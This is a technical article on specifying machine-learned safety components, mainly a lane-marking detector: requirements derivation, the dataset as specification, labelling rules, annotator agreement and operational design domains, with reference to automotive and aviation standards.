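# Specifiability of machine-learned safety components: checking that the data cover the operating conditions and that the model does what was intended

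## What specifiability means for a learned safety component

Specifiability is the extent to which a list of requirements can describe a system correctly and completely. It is an old concern in engineering, but a more difficult one for components that learn their behaviour from examples. Nobody writes the rules a neural network uses to find a runway in a camera image. An assessor therefore has to ask what the developers wanted the network to do, where they wrote it down, and whether the finished network does it.

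In safety engineering, a safety function is meant to bring equipment into a safe state, or keep it there, with respect to a specific hazardous event. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on such functions working correctly. Both definitions come from IEC 61508, the basic standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, adopts them for AI. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) defines a requirement as an identifiable element of a specification that people can validate and use to verify an implementation. This white paper came out of DEEL, a French and Canadian research programme, and its contributors worked for aircraft, car and railway companies.

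Supervised machine learning starts from pairs (x_i, u_i), where x_i is an input such as an image and u_i is its label, the answer the developers want for it. An algorithm adjusts the parameters θ of a function h_θ so that its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Developers use training data for this adjustment and keep separate test data to estimate how often the finished model errs. In machine learning, "validation" means checking whether training has converged, but in safety engineering it means checking whether the system is the right one to have built. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions for which developers designed a system.

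One example of a learned safety component is a lane-marking detector, a neural network that receives images from a camera behind the windscreen and returns the positions of the painted lines on either side of the vehicle. A lane-keeping function uses those positions to warn the driver or correct the steering before the vehicle drifts out of its lane.

### A narrow sense and a wide one

People use "specifiability" narrowly to mean that someone can write the requirements, and more widely to mean that the data and the trained model also capture them.

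The DEEL white paper defines specifiability narrowly, as the extent to which a list of requirements can describe the system correctly and completely. It is one of eight properties, including data quality, robustness and verifiability, that the working group thought jointly necessary, though not sufficient, for using machine learning in its industries. If this definition is taken literally, a team could determine specifiability before training anything. But in the chapter on specifiability, Delseny and colleagues use the word more broadly, to mean the ability to capture a system's needs and constraints. They count the dataset as part of the specification, and the open problems they list concern behaviour that appears only during training.

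Specifiability has the same range of meanings in TR 5469. The report's main list of properties has no entry for it, and the closest match is a discussion of complex environments and vague specifications. The word appears in an annex's worked examples, available in the identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). For a car's camera system, the question is narrow: how to specify a pedestrian's appearance in an image. The table that follows covers the amount of data, the weather and road types in it, its division between training and testing, and the labelling of lane boundaries. For a warehouse robot, the annex includes explicit questions about how the training images map to the operating environment and how many of them are enough.

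A component can be specifiable in one sense but not the other. A team might write excellent requirements for the lane-marking detector and then collect images only on sunny motorways. Or it might collect images on every kind of road but write down almost no requirements, and then nobody can tell whether the images are the right ones. It seems safest to use "specifiability" on its own only for the narrow sense, and to name the data and the model whenever the question extends to them.

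### Where learning breaks the chain

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, arranges software development in a V. The left side runs from the software safety requirements through the architecture and unit design to the code, and the right side consists of the tests for each level. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) write in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* that this process gives traceability from requirement to design to code to verification. If engineers programmed the lane-marking detector by hand, the requirement to report the nearest line on the left would lead to a design with an edge filter and a line-fitting step, and a reviewer could point to the code that implements the requirement.

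Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, identify what goes wrong when a trained model replaces that code. Following Spanfelner and colleagues, they point out that the left side of the V relies on the assumption that engineers have fully specified each component's behaviour and can verify each refinement against its specification. Using a training set in place of a specification violates this assumption, because a training set is necessarily incomplete. Training doesn't count as verification either, because the trained model is correct by construction with respect to its training set, up to the limits of the model and the algorithm. Its success on those images is therefore not independent evidence that it behaves correctly.

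The break is confined to the unit design, the middle piece that would explain how an arrangement of pixels leads to an output. Engineers can still state a high-level requirement such as "identify pedestrians" and trace it up to the hazards it addresses. They can also write requirements for the data and check the data against them.

Salay and colleagues suggest that perception can be inherently unspecifiable, because it deals in human categories such as "pedestrian", which rules capture only in part and which also need examples. If they are right, even a more diligent team could not write the missing specification. A team that could describe completely what a lane marking looks like in pixels could program the detector directly, and Salay and colleagues would allow the standard to require conventional programming for such functions. For perception, they would relax the requirement for completeness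 and ask for partial specifications where these are possible. Their example is that a pedestrian is less than 9 feet tall, which can filter out some false detections. A similar rule for the lane-marking detector might be that the two lines bounding a lane do not cross a few metres ahead of the car. Such rules exclude certain wrong outputs but do not determine the right output for any image.

The danger of leaving behaviour unspecified is that training determines it. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, warn that a model without a proper specification may learn something its designers did not want, and that the system may then behave in ways they did not intend. This can happen because training favours agreement with the labels, and several different rules may agree with them equally well. For example, if a guardrail ran parallel to the right-hand line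 in every training image, a network that located the line from the guardrail would score as well as one that located it from the paint. The difference would appear when the network encountered a road without a guardrail.

The 2020 paper by Mohseni and colleagues says that data-driven training makes it impossible to pose specific safety constraints, while the 2021 survey calls this "challenging" in a nearly identical sentence. "Challenging" is better supported, because a height limit on pedestrians, for example, is a specific constraint that developers can check. The survey recommends partial specification through the training data and their coverage, and splitting a large learned component into smaller ones with smaller tasks.

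### The pedestrian, and the dataset as specification

Delseny and colleagues use the word "pedestrian" to show how hard it is to write the requirements themselves. If a detector must find pedestrians, its specification needs to define the term. Merriam-Webster's definition, "a person going on foot", excludes people in wheelchairs, whom the detector must also find. They therefore replace "pedestrian" with "person", which matches the intent but is very ambiguous. The dictionary defines "person" as "human", which does little to resolve the ambiguity. Each definition replaces a term with a supposedly more primitive one, and the process never reaches a fixed point.

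The dictionary definition that left out wheelchair users was invalid because it stated the wrong thing, as the authors concede in a footnote, and a careful reviewer could have caught the error. The ambiguity of "person" is a different fault, which no amount of review will remove. The authors also grant that every non-mathematical definition has this weakness, in conventional software as much as in machine learning. It is a greater problem here because the specification refers to a human being, while the component receives a grid of pixel values. Lane markings are also hard to specify completely, although road authorities regulate their width and colour. The regulations describe fresh paint and leave open how much of a line may wear away before the detector should stop reporting it, or what the detector should do with an old line that still shows through beneath a new one.

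When developers cannot fully define a person in words, they show the algorithm thousands of labelled examples to complete the definition. Delseny and colleagues conclude that the dataset is part of the specification, and in some cases perhaps the only way to specify the intended function. The dataset must therefore meet at least the quality demands that apply to any other specification item, such as correctness, completeness, consistency and accuracy. It may also have to be representative of the real environment, since otherwise the specification would be incomplete.

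A dataset is a limited specification. A single labelled image meets the test for a requirement in a narrow sense, since a reviewer can judge whether the label is right and a tester can compare the model's output with it. But it fixes the answer at one point only and leaves open what should happen on the same road a second later. The Bureau of Indian Standards text describes two further difficulties. A dataset contains no individual statements, so nobody can trace a particular behaviour back to its source. Its parts also can't be changed independently, because images added to reduce one risk affect the measures against other risks, whereas an engineer can usually amend one written clause without affecting the others around it.

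Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, propose treating test data as the requirements specification and training data as the design specification. Developers ordinarily collect one pool of data and divide it, so the test images resemble the training images, but the relation of either to real operation is unknown. Under the proposal, developers would first state the distribution of the test data and then collect data to match. In the paper's example, 40% of the test data comes from fine days, 30% from fine nights, 20% from rainy days and 10% from rainy nights, and each condition has a required performance. The model must recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles on a fine day, and 85% of each on a fine night. A reviewer can dispute these specific percentages, but they do not address the dictionary problem, because somebody must already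 have decided which figures in the images are pedestrians.

### Four places where meaning can be lost

Four conversions separate what people want from what the installed component does: intent to requirements, requirements to data, data to model, and model to deployed system. Errors can occur in each.

Intent rarely arrives in a form ready for writing down. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a persistent "specification bottleneck", in which safety requirements lie scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and expectations that people hold without voicing them. Even a specification that looks correct can miss its purpose. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) sets out the reason with a formula based on work by Zave and Jackson:

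D, S ⊨ R

Here R is what people want to be true in the world, S is what the machine must do, and D is what the developers assume about the environment. The formula means that if D holds, meeting S secures R. For the lane-marking detector, R might be that the car never leaves its lane without a warning, S that the detector reports every visible line to within a few centimetres, and D that the lines are visible. When snow hides the lines, D is false, and the detector can meet S by reporting nothing while R fails.

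Developers then have to turn the requirements into data. They may ask for rain and darkness and receive plenty of both but no rainy nights, and a model cannot learn what the data lack. Annotators may also disagree about whether to continue a line across a stretch of missing paint, so the same situation is labelled in two different ways. A test set from the same pool has the same gaps and labelling habits, so it does not reveal these problems, and a model can score very well on it.

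Delseny and colleagues list three sources of error in the conversion from data to model. Approximation error is the distance between the target function and the closest function that the chosen type of model can represent. Estimation error arises because the training set is only a sample of the possible inputs, so the best function for the sample differs from that closest function. Optimisation error is the distance between the best function for the sample and the one the algorithm finds, which may be only a local optimum. If the labels define the target, all three errors can be zero even when the labelling rule is wrong, so this conversion needs to be examined separately from the two before it. TR 5469 states that training may still fail to encode the intended behaviour even when the data are well designed.

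Finally, engineers implement the model so that it runs in a vehicle. Delseny and colleagues leave implementation outside their scope but raise concerns about the effects of floating-point arithmetic and whether response times are predictable. TR 5469 leaves the software that translates a model into executable code to existing safety methods. That seems right for that software, but the processing around the network also matters. If the code that converts pixel positions into metres assumes the wrong camera height, the steering receives a false position even when the network is correct in every image.

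### What must be true at the end

Aviation has a compact statement of the goal in three "overarching properties". The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed them after it began looking, in 2016, for a minimum set of properties that would justify certifying a product, whatever technology it used. As FAA (2022) roughly defines them, intent means that the defined intended behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour. Correctness means that the implementation is correct with respect to that defined behaviour, under foreseeable operating conditions. Innocuity means that any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact. The DEEL white paper has a narrower version of innocuity, "no unacceptable safety impact". Holloway explains each property in detail in a NASA memorandum, *Understanding the Overarching Properties*,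 but cautions that the document is not official guidance.

For the lane-marking detector, intent concerns the conversion from wishes to requirements. Correctness covers the other three conversions, and the "foreseeable operating conditions" in its definition are the operational design domain (ODD). Innocuity concerns anything the detector learned that nobody asked for, such as a reliance on guardrails.

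Delseny and colleagues consider the three properties too abstract, by construction, to show compliance on their own. *From Skepticism to Understanding*, a paper in NASA's archive, lists "too abstract to be practical" among five misconceptions about the properties. The two papers disagree less than this suggests, because Delseny and colleagues also expect engineers to refine the properties before applying them, and see this as an opportunity to create a set for machine learning. FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies the properties to a learned component at level A, the assurance level for functions whose failure would be catastrophic.

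Innocuity is probably the hardest of the three for a learned component. In a conventional program, reviewers can look for code that no requirement accounts for, and coding guidelines for safety software already forbid dead or unreachable code. A network has no separate part to remove, because the same parameters produce both wanted and unwanted behaviour, so the assessor has to look for behaviour that no requirement accounts for. Delseny and colleagues leave open how to identify what training has added, how to judge its effect on safety, and whether to write it into the specification or reject it. Each rejection leads to new data and another round of training, which may add something else, and they also leave open which criteria a team should use to decide when to stop.

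## Writing requirements and labelling rules that can be checked

Engineers derive the requirements for a lane-marking detector from the ways the vehicle could hurt someone. They set a safety goal for each hazard and refine it until it applies to a single component. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, did the first steps of this work for a generic lane-centring system, which steers continuously to keep a car in its lane. Its study produced five safety goals for the vehicle and 47 functional safety requirements for the system. Someone training a neural network still needs a numerical target and a test of whether the network meets it.

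Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, derive numerical requirements from one hazard. Some of the numbers are flawed, but the York team wrote out the derivation explicitly enough for a reader to find where it fails.

### From a lane departure to a model's accuracy

The car in the York case is 1.8 metres wide and drives at a constant 31 metres per second on a US highway with lanes 3.7 metres wide. A neural network finds the lane markings in each camera image. A lane tracker uses them to estimate the car's distance from the lane centre, and a controller steers the car based on that estimate.

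The top-level requirement is that the car stays within the safe drivable area with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour. Perception, which comprises the image processing, the network and the tracker, may account for 4.7 × 10⁻⁹, just under half of this. Its error in the car's lateral position must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames. A centred car has 0.95 metres of lane on either side, so this error leaves 0.29 metres. When the network finds no line, the tracker may extrapolate from earlier ones for at most 0.94 seconds. A lower-level requirement gives this limit as 94 frames, so the camera must deliver 100 frames per second. At that rate, 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, in which the car travels 44 metres.

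At the bottom are the requirements on the model. True positives (TP) are reported lines that exist, false positives (FP) are reported lines that do not, false negatives (FN) are lines the network missed, and true negatives (TN) are cases where it rightly reported nothing. Then:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Accuracy must be at least 0.889. Recall must be above 0.910, so the network must miss fewer than 9% of the lines. Precision must be above 0.995, so fewer than one in 200 reported lines may be false.

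Shahbeigi and colleagues start from a conventional template, which requires the detector to output the detected lane positions whenever markings are visible. A detector could meet that requirement by outputting whatever it detected, even if the detection was wrong. They replace the template with one whose fields require the writer to decide what counts as failure. The entries in the right-hand column are illustrations.

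| Field | What the writer must decide | Possible entry for a lane-marking detector |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The part of the operating conditions in which the requirement applies | US highway, dry, daylight |
| Condition | What must be true for the requirement to take effect | A marking bounds the lane |
| Metric | The quantity the tester computes from the output | Distance between the reported line and the real one |
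| Relation and acceptance criterion | The limit on that quantity | Must not exceed 0.66 m |
| Input number | How many inputs one judgement covers | For more than 143 consecutive frames |
| Probability of failure | How often a violation is tolerable | Below a stated value per hour |
| Confidence | How sure the evidence must make the assessor | 95% |

An empty field can lead to a dispute later. For example, if the input number is missing, nobody can say whether a single bad frame fails the model. The confidence field is the least settled. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave it for later work, and their short description of it covers both how often a condition must hold and how uncertain the requirement is. It seems best to use the confidence field only for uncertainty about the evidence, since the field before it already covers frequency.

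The context and condition fields contain the assumptions. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) treats safety requirements as guarantees that a function must fulfil whenever its inputs satisfy stated assumptions about the environment and the technical context. If a detector gives a wrong output in snow, a tester has to check those assumptions to learn whether the detector failed or the car should not have been using it. The paper also gives an example of a guarantee that no single output can violate, which is that about 80% of the detections a model makes with a confidence score of 0.8 should be correct.

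*Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues, 2022) adds a rule for finding gaps in such a chain. Every system requirement on the learned component should lead to a requirement on the model, the data, or both. Developers who add a requirement of their own should record the reason and report it to the people assessing the safety of the whole system. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (2026) proposes keeping the chain from requirement to metric to test result in a structured file that both reviewers and programs can read. A program could then find requirements that have no test result, but it could not check whether the requirements were sensible.

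### Missed lines, false lines and long runs of either

Missed lines and false lines affect the steering differently. After a miss, the tracker extrapolates, and its estimate is usually about right for a moment. A false line gives the tracker a wrong position that looks like a new measurement. Shahbeigi and colleagues count missed lines, lines reported where there is nothing, and false lines closer to the car than the real one among the most dangerous errors. They treat false lines further away as less serious. They also set a minimum line length of 30 centimetres so that road debris and scraps of worn paint are not counted as lines.

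Reducing one kind of error can also increase the other. A detector usually reports a line when its confidence passes a threshold, and raising the threshold removes false lines but misses more real ones. Under a single combined score, a gain on one side can offset a loss on the other. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, uses a combined score for a stop-sign detector. The system needs correct detection in 95% of frames within 80 metres, very few false detections, and a position within 1.2 metres of the true one. Hawkins combines all three into one threshold of 0.90 on mean average precision, a standard score that rewards finding objects, avoiding false ones and placing boxes accurately. He warns that developers must understand how the three measures combine, and requires a justification that the threshold satisfies each of them,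 which separate limits would make unnecessary.

The stop-sign case also shows how easily a requirement's wording can differ from its intended meaning. The requirement on false detections states that where no sign exists, the component shall not detect one "with a probability > 99% per frame". Hawkins presumably means that the detector must report no sign in more than 99% of such frames. Read literally, the requirement would also allow a detector that reported a sign in 98% of them.

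None of these rates limits how long an error lasts. If the lane-marking detector is wrong in 2.7% of frames over an hour of driving, its accuracy is 0.973 however the errors are distributed. The tracker can bridge single-frame errors scattered across the hour, but if the errors are consecutive, the detector is wrong for 97 seconds, during which the car travels three kilometres. The York chain therefore has a separate requirement on consecutive frames without a detection. It counts true negatives as well as misses, because where the road has no paint, the network is right to report nothing but the tracker still has nothing to follow.

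### Checking the derivation

Shahbeigi and colleagues obtain the accuracy requirement from a model of how errors persist. Consecutive frames look alike, so a network that fails on one is more likely to fail on the next. The model has an initial failure rate *p*, a growth factor of 1.05 per frame, and a ceiling of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ on the probability of failing throughout 143 frames. From these the authors obtain *p* < 0.027, and so an accuracy of at least 0.973. They do not print the equation, but this one reproduces their figure:

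p × 1.05p × 1.05²p × … × 1.05¹⁴²p = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

Each factor is the probability that a frame fails, given that all earlier frames failed. Collecting the terms gives p¹⁴³ × 1.05¹⁰¹⁵³ = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so p = 0.027.

The factors keep growing. They exceed 1 from the 76th frame and the last is about 27, but a probability cannot exceed 1. Capping the factors at 1 raises the bound from 0.027 to about 0.24 and lowers the accuracy it implies from 0.973 to about 0.76. With this cap, a failure that has lasted about 30 frames is certain to continue, so the other 113 frames add no protection. A limit of 60 frames would give the same bound as a limit of 143.

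The result depends almost entirely on the growth factor. If frames failed independently, a network could be wrong in 86% of them and still meet the ceiling, because 143 failures in a row would be very unlikely. The paper gives no measurement to support its growth factor of 1.05. A team could measure it from recorded drives by counting how often an error that has lasted a given number of frames continues into the next.

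The paper adopts a required accuracy of 0.889, rather than 0.973 or 0.76. It explains that this figure balances the calculated value against architectural mitigations and offline validation results, but does not specify the mitigations or how much each contributes. An accuracy of 0.889 allows an error rate of 0.111, four times the bound just derived. The requirement may still be cautious, since an error rate of 0.111 meets the ceiling by a wide margin under the capped model. But the published derivation does not show how 0.889 was reached. The use of validation results is also a concern, because if the figure reflects what some model had already achieved, meeting it is weak evidence of safety. An assessor should ask for the missing step in the derivation.

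The units also do not match. The ceiling of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ applies to a run of 143 frames, while the perception budget is per hour. An hour contains about 2,500 such runs end to end, so the ceiling adds up to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, some 300 times the budget. The paper leaves its full derivations to a later one, which may contain the conversion. Correcting the mismatch would change the bounds only slightly, from 0.027 to 0.026 and, with the cap, from 0.24 to 0.20.

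The recall and precision figures rest on a different assumption about errors. To limit runs without a detection, the authors require that the network report nothing in at most 79.8% of frames. They calculate this limit as the 94th root of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is valid only if frames are independent. They then combine it with the bound of 0.027, not the adopted error rate of 0.111, to get a recall of 0.910 and a precision of 0.995. These two requirements make the accuracy requirement of 0.889 redundant, because any model that meets them on a given dataset has an accuracy above 0.905, whatever the mix of frames. They do not, however, guarantee an accuracy of 0.973 (1 − 0.027).

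The last requirement limits how far a correctly detected line may be from its true position. Its mean squared error must be less than "0.66 m", but a squared distance is measured in m². If the limit is 0.66 m², the root mean square error may reach 0.81 metres, more than the 0.66 metres the requirement should enforce. A limit of 0.44 m² would correct this, but a limit on the average can still allow large individual errors. For example, if nine lines in ten are exactly right and the tenth is 2.5 metres out, the mean squared error is 0.625 m². The model would pass the 0.66 m² limit with a line misplaced by more than half a lane, and that line would still count as a success in accuracy, recall and precision. A requirement closer to the hazard would state how often, and for how many frames in a row, the position error may exceed 0.66 metres.

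### Rules that hold for every image

All these requirements are rates, so a detector can meet them and still give an absurd answer for a particular image. Partial specifications apply to individual answers. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) defines a partial specification as a formal constraint that every input-output pair must satisfy. It allows one or more outputs for each legal input, whereas a complete specification allows exactly one.

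The basic form is a precondition and a postcondition. For a function F and any input I:

if I satisfies the precondition, then (I, F(I)) must satisfy the postcondition

For the lane-marking detector, the precondition might be that the camera is working and correctly exposed, and the postcondition that the two reported lines are between 2.5 and 4.5 metres apart. For a component that answers yes or no, Salay and Czarnecki use necessary and sufficient conditions. The height limit on pedestrians is a necessary condition. Having two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and upright, is sufficient, but many pedestrians do not fit that description. Even the height limit involves judgement. Salay and Czarnecki claim only that it is very likely to hold, and they set it at 8 feet, down from 9 in their 2017 paper with Queiroz.

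Other constraints specify how the output should respond when the input changes. An invariant is a change to the input that should not affect the output, such as slightly darkening the image. The behaviour that such small changes should preserve becomes a robustness requirement. An equivariant is a pair of changes, g to the input and g′ to the output, with F(g(I)) = g′(F(I)). For example, if a road image is mirrored, the detector's left and right lines should swap places. A tester can check this without labels, but writing the rule properly still takes some knowledge of roads. On a divided US highway the left edge line is yellow and the right one is white, so the mirrored image shows a road that does not exist, and a detector that uses colour may justifiably violate the rule.

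Salay and Czarnecki want developers to write the strongest partial specification they can, together with requirements for the dataset. They also make conventional programming compulsory for any requirement that a team can specify completely. When a team cannot completely specify a requirement, it can sometimes substitute a stricter one that it can. For example, "Detect all obstacles within 10 metres" covers pedestrians without defining them, and engineers can program it using lidar and radar. This substitution does not help the lane-marking detector, because a painted line is flat.

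Salay and Czarnecki calculate that, without a specification for a component, only about half of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262 remain usable, weighted by how strongly the standard recommends each one. Developers can also use a partial specification to guide training, check outputs while the car is driving, and find faulty labels, such as two labelled lines that cross just ahead of the car.

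Formal rules have the same problem as dictionary definitions, in that they rely on terms that also need defining. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. Legs and torsos, for example, are as hard to define as pedestrians. Similarly, checking the rule that lane markings lie on the road surface requires first finding the road surface. Rules about the output alone avoid this problem. Once the detector has reported the positions of two lines in metres, checking the distance between them takes only arithmetic.

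Such rules are easy to check but weak. A detector that ignored the camera and always reported two straight lines 3.7 metres apart, centred on the car, would satisfy the spacing rule, the mirror rule and the darkening rule, even though a car steered by it would leave the road at the first bend. Partial specifications therefore have to be used alongside accuracy requirements, which depend on labels.

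### Labelling rules

Suppose a dashed line has worn down to fragments 20 centimetres long. Under the York team's minimum of 30 centimetres, a detector that reports a fragment produces a false positive. If the annotators drew a line through the fragments because a driver would still see one, the same output is a true positive, and a detector that reports nothing has missed a line. Recall and precision therefore change with the labelling rule even when the network and images stay the same, so the rule is part of the requirement and needs the same review as the rest of it.

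Hawkins's labelling rule for the stop-sign detector requires every bounding box to contain the entire sign, even where something obscures part of it. The team trains its annotators on partly obscured signs and checks a random sample of boxes. The rule is clear, but the test is incomplete because the document does not give the number of boxes to check or the number of errors to accept. The rule also would not transfer directly to lane markings. An annotator can infer the hidden part of a stop sign from its standard shape, but a line that disappears behind a lorry may end there or bend away.

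For lane markings, a usable rule might require annotators to continue a line across a gap of up to three metres if there is paint at both ends, to mark the bridged part as inferred, and to choose "cannot tell" when they would otherwise be guessing. The requirement on the model must then specify how the test counts inferred and undecided stretches. If testers leave these stretches out without reporting it, the test will miss the worn and hidden lines on which the detector is most likely to fail.

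Labelling rules are harder to maintain than to write. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 people in the automotive industry and in research about the instructions they give annotators. Gaps in the treatment of edge cases came up in 16 of the 19 interviews. Some teams did not know whether a construction worker counted as a pedestrian. Annotators interpreted an instruction to mark only the visible parts of an object in different ways, although it seemed precise. Teams often changed the rules in the middle of a project, and one participant could not trace which version of the annotations had caused which problem. Participants recommended trying the rules out on annotators before full use, explaining the purpose of each label, and recording which version of the rules applied to each batch. This record seems indispensable for a safety component,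 because a dataset labelled under two definitions of a worn line contains two specifications, and without the record nobody can tell which labels follow which definition.

*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) sorts the labelling errors themselves into 18 types, apparently from the same set of interviews. Six concern completeness, such as a missing note that an object is partly hidden; five concern accuracy, such as a wrong class or a misplaced box; and seven concern consistency, such as disagreement between annotators. Practitioners compared the list to the catalogues of failure modes that safety engineers already use. It is weaker as a catalogue of this kind because the researchers dropped any error that came up three times or fewer, and a rare labelling error may still be dangerous.

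Of the signs that a labelling rule is unclear, disagreement between annotators is the easiest to measure. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, report an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, their second labels matched their first only 81% of the time. Lane markings are probably less open to interpretation than web pages, but the result shows that even a careful annotator's labels can change over time and so are not a fixed standard.

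Raw agreement can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Teams often use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement they would expect by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the chance agreement. Suppose two annotators each judge 95% of road stretches to have a visible line, and they agree on 94% of stretches. Chance alone would give 90.5% agreement, so kappa is only 0.37. The annotators agree about the easy stretches but hardly at all about the difficult ones. Kappa is easy to confuse with percentage agreement. In their coding of the interviews, Saeeda and colleagues equate a kappa of 0.8 with 80% agreement, which would be true only if chance agreement were zero.

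High agreement shows that annotators understood a rule in the same way, but the rule or the labels could still be wrong. Interviews cannot supply an error rate, so a team has to measure its own by auditing labels. Experts relabel a random sample without seeing the original answers, settle their differences, and count the mistakes. They should count separately for worn, wet and hidden lines, because an average over mostly clean paint would hide the errors that matter. One interview participant described cutting manual checks from 10% of the data to 5% to save money. Whether 5% is enough depends on how many labels that is and what error rate the team needs to rule out.

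The precision requirement allows one false report in 200, which gives an idea of how much labelling error a team can tolerate. If a detector is perfect but the annotators overlooked one in every hundred lines it reports, its measured precision is 0.99 and it fails the requirement. It is more dangerous if the network has learned the annotators' habit of overlooking faint lines, because the test then counts its misses as successes.

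Developers who use an existing dataset also accept the labelling rules its creators chose. *Towards Scenario- and Capability-Driven Dataset Development and Evaluation* (2024) derived requirements for lane-detection data from the driving task, compared a broad range of published datasets against them, and found that critical features lacked labels. If a dataset does not record whether a line is worn, nobody can use it to test a requirement about worn lines without relabelling it.

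### When no component reports the lines

The recall and precision requirements and the labelling rules depend on some component outputting lane markings. An end-to-end model produces steering commands from camera images without having to output lane markings, so these requirements and rules cannot be applied to it, though the car must still stay within the drivable area. Salay and Czarnecki leave such models out of their adaptation of ISO 26262 and assume that learning implements single components within a conventional architecture.

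Developers could add a second output to the model that reports the lines and test that output instead. The test would be relevant only if the steering depended on the reported lines, and a network might report every line correctly but steer by the car in front. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* therefore recommends building the system around explicit interfaces. The perception part would pass on a structured description of the scene, including its uncertainty and an explicit "unknown" where necessary, and the planning part would act on that description. Engineers can then write requirements for each interface.

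According to the paper, however, each conversion between sensor data, symbols and physical action can lose information, and developers choose end-to-end models partly to avoid that loss. The paper proposes a research agenda and does not compare the two designs. Without such interfaces, a team can test its safety requirement only on the behaviour of the whole car, where failures at the required rate are far too rare to count in ordinary test driving.

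### Requirements drafted with help from machines

The same agenda proposes using foundation models, large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, to draft requirements. These models could read the various documents that contain safety requirements and suggest preconditions, postconditions and test scenarios. One example, TARGET, translates traffic rules into a small formal language and checks the result against that language before building simulator scenarios from it. Another, SAFE, does something similar with crash reports and road sketches. According to the paper, every draft is a candidate that must be checked independently for correct form, consistency, traceability to the system's requirements, and agreement with observed behaviour.

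These checks would catch a contradictory requirement or one that refers to a quantity the system does not have, but not one that is well formed, consistent and wrong, such as a minimum line length that excludes real markings. Agreement with observed behaviour is also a doubtful criterion, because if a detector has always ignored faint lines, a requirement drawn from its records may specify that it should ignore them. Somebody who knows the hazard still has to approve each draft, and reviewers could become less careful if a machine produces hundreds of plausible drafts.

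*From Failure to Alignment* uses failures to improve the requirements. Engineers draw a goal model, a diagram that breaks a goal such as safe crossing into smaller goals and the assumptions behind them. A program then generates simulated scenarios to find failures, and the engineers trace each failure back to a goal or an assumption. In the paper's example, an automatic braking system consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to brake. The developers could then change the data, the model, the surrounding system or the requirements themselves. Fine-tuning the detector on 1,000 labelled images of children cut collisions in the failing scenarios from 100% to zero in normal weather, while retraining on 50 examples had almost no effect. Braking gently at low confidence, without retraining, reduced collisions with children to 2 in 25 runs.

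The evidence for the method is weaker than these figures suggest. The improvements came from standard techniques, and the authors do not claim to have isolated the goal model's contribution. They did not compare the method with another process, involved no actual stakeholders, and grouped the failures by hand. Some of the diagnoses also look doubtful. The paper attributes continued late braking with a larger detector to its longer computing time, but the extra time was 1.6 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 kilometres per hour moves about two centimetres.

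According to the paper, the cycle of finding and repairing failures may never converge. If a detector fails in fog, the team can improve the detector or add an assumption that there is no fog. Either change makes the formal argument valid again, but adding the assumption helps only if the car can recognise fog and stops relying on the detector when it appears.

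## Defining the operating conditions the component must handle

If a team decides that its lane-marking detector need not work in fog, it has to write down how low visibility must be to count as fog and whether the same limit holds at night, so that other people can apply the decision. These decisions go into the operational design domain (ODD). Data collection, testing and the checks that run while the car is driving all rely on the ODD, so a mistake in it affects more of the work than a mistake in any single requirement.

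### How engineers write an ODD

An ODD starts from a taxonomy, a hierarchical list of attributes that can describe an operating environment. For road vehicles, the usual reference is ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), which sets requirements for the taxonomy and for the format of an ODD definition that uses it. The taxonomy's top level has three branches: scenery, such as roads and junctions; environmental conditions, such as weather; and dynamic elements, which are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

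Engineers then write statements that each give one attribute a value or a range with a unit, and mark that value or range as included or excluded. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) adapts this table for aircraft and explains what the two marks mean. An included value means that the system works under that condition in every combination with the other included values. An excluded value means that nobody may operate the system under that condition.

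Requiring the component to handle every combination of the listed conditions is a large commitment. A table that includes heavy rain and unlit roads at night also includes heavy rain on an unlit road at night, even if its writers considered them only separately. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that their table cannot express conditions that link several attributes or conditions that change over time.

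OpenODD can express such links. It is a data model and exchange format from ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes. ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 in April 2025, and developers can write it as structured text, as a spreadsheet or in a language for driving scenarios. In the earlier concept paper for OpenODD, ASAM gives the example of a vehicle that may drive at up to 80 km/h, but more slowly in heavy fog:

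weather = heavy fog ⇒ speed ≤ 40 km/h

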